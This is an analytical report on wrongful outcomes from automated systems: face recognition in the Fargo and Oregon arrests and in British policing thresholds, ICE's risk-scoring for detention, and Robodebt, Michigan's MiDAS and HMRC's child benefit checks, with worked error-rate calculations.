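1. Cameras had filmed a woman using a fake ID at several banks. An investigator in the neighbouring city of West Fargo searched for the photograph on the ID, not the woman on film, using Clearview AI, a commercial face search tool that PPC Land names. The tool returned a social media photograph of Lipps. Fargo police submitted the surveillance images only after the case had become a scandal, and other people then came to their attention, according to KVRR's *Fargo Police admit errors in Angela Lipps investigation, implement new AI policy*.
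2. West Fargo police did not have enough evidence to charge anyone in their own case, but gave Fargo the lead at its request. Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had searched the surveillance images too, their chief, Dave Zibolski, said in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). A phone call could have corrected that.
3. A Fargo detective wrote in court documents that Lipps appeared to match the suspect's facial features, body type and hairstyle. Her complaint describes differences in build, facial features and tattoos.
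4. Officers knew that Lipps lived in Tennessee, but nobody contacted her before the arrest. Her lawyers have seen no sign that anyone checked whether she had travelled to North Dakota, according to KFGO's *Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation* (2026).
5. The local prosecutor's office reviewed the case and let it proceed.
6. A Tennessee jail held Lipps for months while the authorities dealt with alleged probation violations from earlier, unrelated offences. North Dakota then held her on a $100,000 bond that she couldn't pay. Zibolski said that nobody had notified his department when she reached the local jail, and that it could have resolved the matter sooner if someone had.
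7. Her lawyer produced bank records showing that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. Prosecutors heard about them on 12 December and dismissed the charges on 23 December, according to IBTimes UK's *Grandma Jailed for 5 Months After Facial Recognition Error*. She left jail the next day.

The software may not have made a mistake. As Zibolski pointed out, a person who uses a fake ID may not be the person pictured on it. If the thief's card carried a photograph of Lipps, the search found the right face, and a stricter threshold would not have helped her. An accuracy test would then count the search as a success, just as it would count the Los Angeles plates that cameras read correctly but checked against an outdated list.

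The checks that did take place added little new information. The detective looked for the same resemblance the software had measured, and the prosecutors reviewed a file the detective had put together. Calling West Fargo or looking at Lipps's bank records would have brought in outside facts and taken perhaps a few hours.

The police have changed their account more than once. They first said that they had used the right safeguards and that the match came from a state agency's tool. In March 2026 Zibolski admitted mistakes and apologized to the public, but not to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. He said he had found no malicious or intentional conduct, only perhaps a lack of knowledge or an oversight. According to O'Neal, a lawyer writing for FindLaw, Zibolski has also maintained that the charges rested on more than the face match. His interim successor told A&E that the first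 investigation "could have been more complete" and that prosecutors might file the charges again.

Fargo's temporary rules, described in Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026), restrict face searches to the criminal investigation division, require a unit commander's approval and allow only state or federal agencies to run them. The rules would have kept Fargo from using West Fargo's search, but a state agency's search could also return an innocent lookalike. Requiring detectives to establish where a suspect was at the time of the crime would guard against mistaken matches from either source.

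Fargo could argue that the probation matter, not the face match, kept Lipps in jail for part of those five months. Cascade severity still includes that time if she would have stayed free without the match, which is likely but unproven. If so, the same false match does more harm to someone with a criminal record than to someone without one.

### What counts as corroboration

ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, held that the constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime. He was ruling in a lawsuit over a face recognition match, brought by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, had arrested in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, after Vizcay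 Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

The judge also refused, at this stage, to give Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from lawsuits unless they violated clearly established rights. The judge saw "good reason" to think that no warrant would have been issued if Kilmer had fully explained how he settled on Osorio. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. The ruling only lets the case continue, and it doesn't bind other courts. According to the complaint, Florence police already had a policy that allowed face recognition only as a source of leads, but if Osorio's account is right, it did not protect him.

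The figures in the table above are consistent with the ruling. A list produced at the 0.70 threshold includes the right person about one time in four and may also include several other people, so an officer with no other evidence has a weak case against anyone on it.

Calling a face recognition match a "lead" does not settle what corroborates it. Detroit's settlement with Robert Williams, announced in 2024, is stricter. Software had wrongly linked his driver's licence photograph to security video of a shoplifter. Besides paying him $300,000, the city agreed to bar arrests based solely on face recognition results, as well as arrests based on a photo line-up generated from a face search (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*). A witness who picks the software's candidate from a line-up may only be noticing the resemblance that put the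 candidate there, but to a judge the match and the witness's choice look like separate pieces of evidence.

Detroit police also agreed to review their face recognition cases from 2017 to 2023 and to notify a prosecutor if they find an arrest made without independent evidence. The review may uncover errors that no lawsuit has revealed. Phil Mayor, an ACLU lawyer, said people arrested after a scan and a line-up often face strong pressure to plead guilty, especially if they have a criminal record. A false match that ends in a guilty plea looks like a success in police statistics.

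Officers can also use a match to dismiss evidence that should make them question it. When police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, arrested Richard Dillon in 2023 for allegedly trying to lure a child, he told them he had been more than 300 miles away. They used the face match to discredit his alibi, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. He was later cleared and is now suing. CBS News reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. Like the counts of wrongful traffic stops, that figure covers only the cases that became public.

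### Unequal error rates in the British test

In the laboratory's tests, false matches were much more common for some groups than for others. The table shows how often a search returned a match when the person pictured was not on file.

| Person in the picture | Threshold 0.70 | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 11.6% | 0.04% | 0.0% |
| Asian | 43.7% | 4.0% | 0.2% |
| Black | 51.0% | 5.5% | 0.6% |
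| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 1.2% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

At a setting of 0.90, the software made no false matches for any group, but it found only 87% of the Black volunteers who were on file, compared with 91% of the white volunteers and 98% of the Asian volunteers.

Wilding and Boffey reported that false matches were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women at certain settings. This is correct at a threshold of 0.80, where the rates are 9.9% and 0.1%, but the lower rate is probably based on very few false matches, perhaps only one, so the ratio is imprecise. At 0.70, where there are many more errors to count, the rate for Black women is about five times the rate for white women. The gap is real at both thresholds. Raising the threshold can increase the ratio between groups while greatly reducing the number of people affected, and total harm depends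 on that number.

The people at risk are those on file who resemble the person in the picture, and they usually belong to the same group. The laboratory therefore also estimated who would come top of the wrong lists if the people in the pictures had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as people arrested in England and Wales. At 0.70, white men would be 29% of the wrong top candidates, although they make up 69% of arrests. Black women would be 9% of the wrong top candidates, although they make up 1% of arrests. The laboratory noted that whose pictures police choose to search for can affect this balance more than the software's bias does.

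### The British threshold dispute

The laboratory gave the Home Office its first findings in March 2024, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026). Police chiefs learned of the bias that September. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British forces, ordered a higher threshold but reversed the order a month later after forces complained. Wilding and Boffey, who saw the council's documents, report that the higher threshold cut the share of searches returning a potential match from 56% to 14%.

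According to the documents, the change greatly reduced the bias but had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Forces complained that a once effective tactic now gave results of limited benefit. In its defence, the Home Office said that trained officers carefully review every result before anyone acts on it. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database. If the reviews work that well, a false match takes a few minutes of an officer's time, and a low threshold makes sense.

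Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's face recognition, called convenience "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights" and added that wrong matches also waste police resources. The deputy commissioner of the data regulator, the ICO, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that the regulator had heard of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police.

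The Home Office and the police council refused to reveal the threshold now in use. But the Home Office has said that at the police's setting the software finds more than 99% of people who are on file. In the laboratory's results, the software reaches that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where the groups' false match rates differ most.

The drop from 56% to 14% does not show how many real leads police lost, because it counts every search that returned anybody, right or wrong. At 25,000 searches a month, it means 3,500 lists instead of 14,000. There are two rough ways to estimate how many of the missing 10,500 lists included the right person:

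- If police pictures scored as well as the volunteers' and the higher threshold was as strict as 0.90, the remaining lists included about 92% of the suspects who were on file. The missing lists then included at most about 300 more.
- The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner counted 57 positive results from 3,813 Police Scotland searches of the database in 2023–24, or 1.5%. The same rate across Britain would give about 375 real leads a month from all 14,000 lists.

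The first estimate may be too low, because true matches from blurry pictures get lower scores, so a strict threshold removes more of them. The second depends on how carefully Scottish officers recorded their results. Both suggest that police lost a few hundred real leads a month.

To apply a severity weight, the chiefs would have had to compare those leads with the harm from the other 10,200 or so lists. If the reviewing officers let one such list in 10,000 lead to a wrongful arrest, the lower threshold produces about 300 real leads for each wrongful arrest, which many people would accept. If they let through one in 100, it produces about three, which few people would accept. The right threshold therefore depends on how often reviewers miss a wrong match. The absence of reported wrongful arrests is only weak evidence that they rarely do, because a force can report only the mistakes it has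 noticed.

The police inspectorate has since found that the reviews don't always work. According to its November 2026 report, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), some investigators did not know the results were intelligence and not evidence, and some acted without enough corroborating enquiries. In a small number of cases, officers took inappropriate action because they relied too heavily on a match. It is therefore hard to assume that reviewers catch nearly all false matches. Any they miss will fall mostly on the groups with the most false matches, unless reviewers are better at catching those groups' errors.

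The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm that it says can run at settings with no significant difference between groups. It also announced new safeguards and an independent watchdog in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November. A better algorithm would reduce false matches, but the police would still have to choose a threshold.

Police need not use the same match threshold for every search. The Home Office says that police also use face searches to identify missing and dead people, where a wrong candidate is unlikely to lead to an arrest. A low threshold suits those cases. For a suspected shoplifter, the threshold should be much higher, because a missed lead does little harm and a wrongful arrest does a lot. A murder inquiry falls in between, since missing the killer could do great harm but so could jailing the wrong person.

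## Face scans and risk scores in immigration detention

The US Department of Homeland Security uses face recognition at airports and in street arrests. A mistake at an airport usually leads to a passport check, but a mistake on the street can lead to detention. Separate software scores the risk of releasing people in custody. Officials have changed its settings several times, more for policy reasons than because of how accurate its predictions were.

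### Airport gates and street arrests

Two of the department's agencies scan faces at airports. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) checks people entering and leaving the country, and the Transportation Security Administration checks passengers at security. The traveller has already claimed an identity, so the software only has to confirm it. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, pointed out in a letter to the department, signed by two dozen other organizations, that officers at both agencies look at a passport or another federal identity document if there is a problem with a match. This check delays the traveller by a few minutes.

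Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and detains people for immigration violations, uses an app called Mobile Fortify, developed by Customs and Border Protection (CBP). An agent points a phone at someone's face, and the app searches government databases and shows a name, a date of birth and any order to remove that person from the country. The app searches for a person's identity instead of checking a claimed one, so it can return an innocent lookalike, as a police face search can. People can't refuse the scan, and the government keeps the photographs for 15 years, including those of US citizens.

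Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, says ICE officials called a face-scan match a "definitive" determination of a person's status and said an officer may ignore evidence of citizenship, including a birth certificate. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the ACLU, quotes Thompson's account but adds "if true", and the account describes a conversation, not a written policy. If officers do work this way, later checks will miss nearly every false match, because officers will disregard the checks.

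The department's own documents describe the app more modestly. An internal privacy analysis says the app is for verifying identity during ICE operations. In it, the department acknowledges that agents may photograph citizens and permanent residents, and privacy officers at ICE and CBP decided that existing privacy documents covered this. A 2023 department directive barred officials from taking enforcement action based only on a face match. According to Stanley, the directive disappeared from the department's website early in the Trump administration. EPIC asked the department whether it still applied.

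Officers should weigh a birth certificate even when it conflicts with a face match. ICE could defend giving the match priority because a certificate has no photograph and someone facing removal has a strong motive to use another person's. But suppose that 95% of matches are correct and the rest are misidentified citizens. Suppose also that one in 50 of the correctly matched people would show a convincing American birth certificate, and that half of the citizens would. Out of 1,000 matches, 19 correctly matched people and 25 citizens would then show a certificate, so more than half of the people with one would be citizens. An officer who ignores documents would detain all 25 citizens.

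EPIC cites a 2025 case in which ICE mistakenly decided that it could deport a US citizen based on "biometric confirmation of his identity", but EPIC does not identify the tool that ICE used.

### Two wrong names in Oregon

The most detailed evidence of how agents use the app comes from a lawsuit over arrests in Oregon, in which officers had to testify. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* summarizes the judge's findings. In October 2025 ICE agents were watching an apartment complex in Woodburn, a town with many agricultural workers, and running licence plates at random through a database. Officers also used Elite, an app that maps people with an "immigration nexus", which could mean any past contact with the immigration authorities, even by someone who had since become a citizen. According to testimony, Elite's leads were generally "not accurate".

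After a man got into a white van, officers ran its plate, found that the registered owner was on a target list and followed the van without confirming who was driving. During the arrests, an officer photographed a woman whom court papers call M-J-M-A- and ran the picture through Mobile Fortify. The app returned a "similar person", but the officer "wasn't sure if it was her or not". A second search returned a different person. Both names were wrong, according to a CBP official's testimony reported by 404 Media in *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*.

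ICE moved her to a detention centre in Washington state the same day. Her lawyers went to court at once, and ICE had released her by 3 November, four days after the arrest, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*.

The officers had already detained her when they scanned her face, so the app did not cause this arrest. The two wrong names also do not show that she was in the country lawfully. But the scan failed as a check on her identity. The officer had doubts and does not seem to have treated the match as definitive, but his doubts did not keep her out of detention. The judge, Mustafa Kasubhai, noted that only fingerprints would have given certainty. According to Stanley, Mobile Fortify can also capture fingerprints, so the officers may have had a better check on the same phone.

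On 27 February 2026 Judge Kasubhai ruled that ICE was probably breaking the law in Oregon by arresting people without a warrant and without assessing whether each was likely to escape. Government lawyers replied that a January memo from the acting head of ICE had dealt with the problem by telling agents to make and document that assessment. Kasubhai was not persuaded that agents were following the memo. The government has appealed.

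Another ICE agent testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day. A target like that makes agents more likely to act on a doubtful match.

### Missing error rates

No one has published a figure for how often Mobile Fortify is wrong on the street. In 2025, Stanley's unanswered questions included whether the agencies had tested the app in real conditions, whether they tracked its errors and which algorithm it used. He cites a finding by NIST, the US standards institute, that even photographs from border crossings are hard for face recognition because people turn their heads, the light is bad and the cameras are cheap. Photographs agents take with a phone during an arrest are likely to be worse.

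The size of the databases also matters. They hold more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026), which is over 6,000 times as many as in the British police test. If each stranger's image had a one-in-a-billion chance of passing the threshold, a search of the whole collection would return 1.2 wrong matches on average. To reduce that to one wrong match per 100 searches, the chance would have to be about one in 120 billion. The app may search only part of the collection, and many images probably show the same person, so the real problem could be much smaller, though only the department could work out its size.

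The number of scans is uncertain too. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026), in the opinion article *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, write that agents used the app throughout a campaign in Minnesota early in 2026. The city of Minneapolis estimates that the campaign led to 4,000 arrests, but it is unclear how many involved a scan. Gurmu and colleagues also argue that errors will fall most heavily on Black migrants, because the technology has historically recognized them less accurately and police already watch them more closely. The British results make the claim about accuracy plausible, although algorithms differ and Mobile Fortify's may do better or worse.

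### Giving the app to local police

*ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, June 2026) reported on an internal department document about a second app, which would let local police check a person's immigration status by comparing their face with hundreds of millions of images. Raw Story's *Unearthed docs show ICE plans to arm police with 'flawed' facial recognition* (2026) names the app as the ICE Task Force Module and puts its scale at more than 1,200 departments in 32 states. Two weeks later, *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) reported that some departments had it.

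Many local forces already have agreements with ICE that let their officers enforce immigration law, so the app would help them with that work. Nate Wessler, an ACLU lawyer whom Cox interviewed, objects that the officers lack the training for it and that the system is known to produce false matches.

Local police would probably also scan groups in which fewer people have removal orders, so a larger share of the app's flags would be wrong. If the app catches 90% of people with an order and wrongly flags one in 1,000 people without one, about 0.4% of its flags are wrong when one in five people scanned has an order. That share rises to about 10% when one in 100 has an order, as might happen at traffic stops. Local officers would also know less about immigration records than ICE agents do.

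### How ICE scores people for detention

After an arrest, ICE has to decide whether to hold the person while an immigration court considers the case. The law requires detention for some groups, such as people with certain convictions. For others, officers can release the person, set a bond of at least $1,500 or refuse bond. Since 2012, a program called the Risk Classification Assessment, similar to the scores that criminal courts use for bail, has recommended what they should do. Officers run it on hundreds of thousands of people a year.

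Evans and Koulish obtained the risk-scoring program's rules through records requests and a lawsuit, and published them in *Manipulating Risk* (2020). The program adds up points for danger to the public, mostly from criminal records. It separately adds up points for flight risk, from factors such as family ties, a stable address and past failures to comply. Cutoffs turn each total into a rating of low, medium or high, and a grid assigns a recommendation to each of the nine possible combinations. A supervisor then accepts the recommendation or overrides it, giving a reason.

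ICE has changed the points, the cutoffs and the grid. The table shows how many of the nine combinations led to each recommendation for people not subject to the mandatory detention rules or an earlier removal order.

| Settings in force | Release | Supervisor decides | Detain, with bond | Detain without bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 to January 2014 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| January 2014 to February 2015 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
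| From February 2015 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 5 |

In January 2014 ICE lowered the maximum score for low danger from 4 points to 3. Two traffic offences in the past five years scored 4 points, so a driver with that record moved from low to medium danger. ICE told its field offices that the changes would bring the program closer to the decisions officers were already making, and that supervisors would need to override it less often. Evans and Koulish found no evidence that people scored as low risk had committed crimes after release. They had asked for the data behind the factors and weights, and ICE produced none.

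A developer who measured accuracy by how often supervisors agreed with the program would have recorded an improvement in 2014, but this would only show that the program had become better at imitating the supervisors.

Some of the changes were lenient. The 2014 settings recommended release for people with low danger and medium flight risk, and the 2015 settings stopped counting minor traffic offences.

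ICE made its largest change to the flight score in February 2015, when it aligned the program with President Obama's enforcement priorities. Anyone who had entered without authorization after 1 January 2014 received 14 points, and 9 points were enough to be rated a high flight risk. The score no longer took into account whether someone had absconded before, had a lawyer or had a pending appeal. Someone who had absconded could therefore score lower than a newcomer who had never missed an appointment.

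The scoring of drunk driving shows the same confusion of risk and priority. The program scored a drunk-driving charge as heavily as kidnapping when recommending whether to detain someone, but removed that score and rated the offence low or moderate when recommending how securely to hold the same person. If the charge indicated that much danger, it should have counted equally in both calculations.

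In 2017 ICE removed its risk-scoring program's option to recommend release. The program could then only recommend detention without bond or leave the decision to a supervisor. The civil liberties group NYCLU (2020) reports that supervisors in the New York office almost always chose detention. Evans and Koulish report that the detention rate of people with no criminal history tripled after the change, although the government was also changing its arrest policy.

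Evans and Koulish found that the program also wrongly put people with certain domestic violence charges in the group that the law requires ICE to detain. ICE then told these people that they could not ask an immigration judge to review their detention, which discouraged them from using the check that might have corrected the error.

### The New York figures

The NYCLU and The Bronx Defenders, a legal aid group, sued ICE in 2020 in *Velesaca v. Decker*, claiming that its New York office had a secret policy of releasing almost nobody. Judge Hellerstein's opinion in the same case, *Velesaca v. Wolf*, relies on an analysis of ICE's data. "Low risk" in the table means that the program scored a person as low for both danger and flight.

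| New York office | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| All cases: released | 16% | under 2% |
| All cases: given a bond | 13% | under 0.1% |
| Low risk: released | 40% | 3% |
| Low risk: given a bond | 7% | 1% |
| Low risk: held without bond | 53% | 96% |

In the later period, ICE held 310 of 322 low-risk people without bond. At the earlier rate, it would have held about 171. If the earlier rates had applied to everyone, roughly 1,900 more people would have been released or given a bond. Low-risk people account for only a minority of these extra detentions because the group is small.

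A senior official in the New York office, William Joyce, denied that any such policy existed and gave reasons for the high rate:

- Of the office's 2,477 arrests in the 2019 fiscal year, 2,108 were of people with a conviction or a pending criminal charge.
- Some of the others already had removal orders.
- Nationally, more people were missing their hearings after release.

Joyce said that officers still reviewed each case and released people who showed that they were neither dangerous nor likely to flee. The regulation does require the person ICE has arrested to show this. Jose Velesaca's case also gave the government some support, since he had two drunk-driving convictions and an immigration judge had denied him bond because of them.

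Hellerstein was not convinced, because the government had not claimed that these factors changed sharply in 2017, so they could not explain a sudden drop. The data also showed more arrests of people with no criminal record. He found that the plaintiffs would probably prove the policy existed, and in spring 2020 he barred the office from applying stricter practices than it had used before June 2017. His finding was preliminary, but the low-risk rows are hard to explain otherwise, because the program had already taken criminal records into account. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention*, a study based on records that ICE had to release, also found blanket detention of low-risk immigrants in the New York area.

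The government pointed out that anyone it detained could ask an immigration judge for bond. This is a real check, and according to the plaintiffs' own complaint, about 40% of people who get a hearing obtain bond. But the hearing can come weeks or months after the arrest. Detention also makes the immigration case harder to win, since few detained people have lawyers. In an earlier national study that Evans and Koulish cite, 14% did, compared with 66% of those who were free.

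By December, ICE was still using the 2017 version of the program, and one of its officials had testified that it had not identified any policy to change, according to a motion by NYCLU (2020). The parties eventually settled, and The Bronx Defenders' *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE* describes the agreement as guaranteeing everyone a fair assessment. In 2025 the lawyers claimed that the office had released one person and offered bond to none between January 2024 and February 2025. That is a detention rate of 99.8%, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE's 'No Release Policy' Is Back In Effect* (2025). President Biden was in office for most of that period, so the practice is not limited to one administration.

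### Whether a better score would have helped

Suppose a more accurate program had correctly identified 1,000 harmless people among those ICE arrested in New York. About 470 of them would have been released or given a bond at the rates before June 2017, but only about 37 at the later rates. The better program would have changed very little by then, because the office was detaining people regardless of their scores.

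Under the threshold formula, if a person with a low score has a 2% chance of fleeing or hurting someone, detention makes sense only if releasing a dangerous or absconding person is at least 49 times as bad as jailing a harmless one for weeks or months. Some voters would accept that ratio. But detention is also expensive for the government, which Evans and Koulish say was paying $208 per person per night.

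Choosing a threshold is a policy decision, and a government that wants to detain more people can lower it. ICE could have done that openly by leaving the risk scores alone and recommending detention at lower ones, and courts could then have asked whether the law allowed it. But it also changed the points used to calculate the scores, so "high flight risk" came to mean little more than that a person had arrived recently. Supervisors could not tell from the label whether the person would flee, and immigration judges could not notice the problem because ICE does not show them the program's results.

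## Automated debt and fraud findings in public benefits

Benefit offices also act on wrong flags, but they send a letter instead of police. They then stop the claimant's payments or claim a debt. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia unlawfully demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people. Michigan wrongly accused tens of thousands of unemployed people of fraud between 2013 and 2015, and in 2025 Britain stopped payments to thousands of families who were entitled to them.

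The three governments' systems compared two sets of records, such as a claimant's reported pay and a tax file, and applied fixed rules to the differences. None used machine learning, but the cases still bear on AI because most of the harm came after claimants were flagged. An agency can replace the rules with a model that estimates the probability of fraud and keep the same letters, deadlines and deductions. Fixed rules let an outsider redo the arithmetic and find the error, which is seldom possible with a trained model.

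### Robodebt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Claimants report their pay every two weeks, and the benefit falls as the pay rises. Employers give the tax office totals for longer periods, often a whole year. From July 2015 the government used those totals to look for past overpayments, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. A Federal Court judge, Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, described how it worked:

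1. Software divided the tax office's total evenly over the fortnights under review.
2. It compared this average with the pay the claimant had reported for each fortnight.
3. If the figures differed, it sent a letter telling the claimant to confirm or correct the tax office's figure by a deadline.
4. If the claimant sent nothing, or too little, the software treated the average as the person's real pay and calculated an overpayment.
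5. The government demanded the money. It could take it from tax refunds or bank accounts, and add a penalty.

The first step gives the right answer only for people who earn about the same every fortnight. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a benefit pays $600 a fortnight, lets the claimant earn $150 without any deduction, and then falls by 50 cents for each extra dollar. A woman has no work for 13 fortnights, reports no pay and collects the full benefit. She then finds a job, stops claiming and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights of the year, a total of $26,000.

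| Per fortnight on benefit | What happened | What averaging assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due | $600 | $175 |
| Benefit received | $600 | $600 |
| Overpayment | $0 | $425 |
| Overpayment over 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,525 |

She owes nothing and gets a bill for $5,525. Averaging has moved half of her wages into the months when she had none.

The error also depends on the dates her employer enters, which she doesn't control. The software often spread the pay over whatever period the employer had entered, according to extracts from the Royal Commission's report reproduced by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023). It would find no debt if her employer entered the dates she actually worked, but the full $5,525 if her employer entered the whole year.

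Peter Whiteford, who advised the Royal Commission, explains in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that averaging especially disadvantaged students because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Officials had averaged income before Robodebt, but "relatively seldom" and usually with the recipient's agreement, according to the Royal Commission's findings as reported in LSJ, a magazine for lawyers.

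The government claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people in this way, roughly $4,100 each, and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them, roughly $2,000 each. These debts had no legal basis, but some of the people had been overpaid, so the 433,000 isn't a count of false positives. About 202,000 other members of the class action had debts that officials had worked out largely from payslips and bank statements, and Murphy thought their claims would probably fail, so the matching also found real overpayments.

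Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, quotes the Royal Commission's finding that in late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the social services department raised doubts about whether averaging was consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet avoided the question by not mentioning averaging. As part of a larger package, it promised savings of $1.7 billion over five years. The Royal Commission reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

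The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019 and promised in 2020 to refund what it had collected. It paid a further $112 million in a first settlement, which Murphy approved in 2021. The Royal Commission then uncovered documents suggesting that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or did not care, and some claimants applied to reopen the case. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million in compensation, or up to $548.5 million with legal and administrative costs. Beach approved that agreement in June 2026. The scheme was meant to save money, but the two settlements could cost the government up to $660.5 million on top of the refunds.

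### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with quarterly wages. In 2013 it began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), a $47 million computer system, to decide who qualified for benefits and who had committed fraud. MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). In many of these cases, no staff member took part in the finding.

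The state later reviewed 22,427 of these fully automated findings and concluded that 93% were wrong, according to a Guardian article held by the AI Incident Database. That is about 20,900 false accusations and a precision of 7%. Some of the people cleared of fraud may still have been overpaid by honest mistake.

Staff had been involved to some degree in a further 28,000 or so cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers the first 14,454 of these to be reviewed. The agency upheld 7,582 and overturned 6,872, or 47.5%. This error rate was much lower than in the cases decided without staff, although the two groups may have differed in other ways. In 72% of the reversals the agency had originally averaged quarterly wages, and staff who work from the same average as the computer will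 tend to reach the same wrong answer.

Suppose a man earns $1,300 a week for the first seven weeks of a quarter, loses his job and claims $350 a week in unemployment benefits for the remaining six. His employer reports $9,100 for the quarter, and the agency divides that by 13 weeks to get $700 a week. He appears to have earned $700 in each of the six weeks for which he reported no earnings, and the agency concludes that he hid it. The alleged overpayment is 6 × $350, or $2,100. Michigan law at the time allowed a penalty of up to four times the overpayment, or $8,400, so he could owe as much as $10,500.

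BridgeDetroit reports that the system imposed such penalties automatically. Some innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). A data import problem also often left the system without the information it needed to judge a case, according to records described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*.

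If the 47.5% rate held for all 28,000 cases with staff involvement, another 13,300 findings were wrong, for a total of about 34,000. Bridge Michigan reports that 40,000 people were wrongly flagged.

The agency stopped the fully automated findings in August 2015, though a lawyer for claimants disputed this the following year. The state agreed to wider reforms in 2017, and in 2022 it reached a $20 million settlement in a lawsuit by people it had falsely accused. It has hired the consultancy Deloitte to replace MiDAS.

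### British child benefit

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Families who move abroad usually lose the right to it, but a parent may have no contact with HMRC between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday, so wrong payments can continue for years. HMRC therefore began comparing its claimants with Home Office travel records. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) examined the results.

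Airlines send passenger details before departure, so the records show who intended to fly, and a family that cancelled at the last minute looks like one that left. HMRC also used only flight data, so someone who flew out and came home by ferry seemed never to have returned, as did people from Northern Ireland who landed in Dublin and drove home across the border. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data* describes the case of Sharna Vincent, whose family had booked a trip to Portugal in October 2023 and missed it because of a serious illness. HMRC's letter came two years later. Another family had stayed behind because their child had a seizure at the departure gate, according to The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*.

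HMRC knew that the travel data could not settle where anyone lived. In a pilot in 2024, experienced staff first checked payroll records and dropped people who still had a job in Britain. Of the 3,656 claimants HMRC then pursued, 61% proved ineligible. Three things changed when it expanded the checks in August 2025:

- HMRC moved the payroll check to the end of the process. The experienced staff were not available, and it judged the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them.
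- It sent people who had travelled to most European countries a 14-page letter and form with 73 questions, which it had not tested.
- The Home Office searched five years of travel instead of one. HMRC had not planned this and noticed only after the expansion had begun.

In both the pilot and the expansion, HMRC stopped payments when it opened a case and then asked for proof of residence. By October 2025 it had stopped payments to 23,794 families. Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, told MPs that by late July 2026 HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 of them as eligible and 9,300 as ineligible, with about 100 cases still open. In Northern Ireland, 744 of 826 families (90%) were eligible. Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* gives a higher total for reinstated cases, which HMRC published in January and corrected in March.

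HMRC told the National Audit Office that staff, not software, made each decision to suspend. This didn't protect claimants much, because staff who see a flight out and no flight back can't tell a cancelled holiday from emigration.

When HMRC ran a simplified payroll check in the autumn, it cleared 5,327 families. If it had run the check before suspending payments, those families would have kept their money. About 8,800 other eligible families would still have lost theirs, because HMRC stopped payments before making enquiries. Dropping the check therefore accounts for a little over a third of the wrongful suspensions.

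HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026. It now looks at payroll records first, includes ferry and Channel Tunnel trips, leaves out people from Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland, and uses shorter forms. Claimants have a month to reply before they lose any money. Of about 650 new cases closed by late July, almost half involved ineligible claimants. That share may rise because those cases take longer to close. In the first round, it rose from 8% at the end of November to 41% by February.

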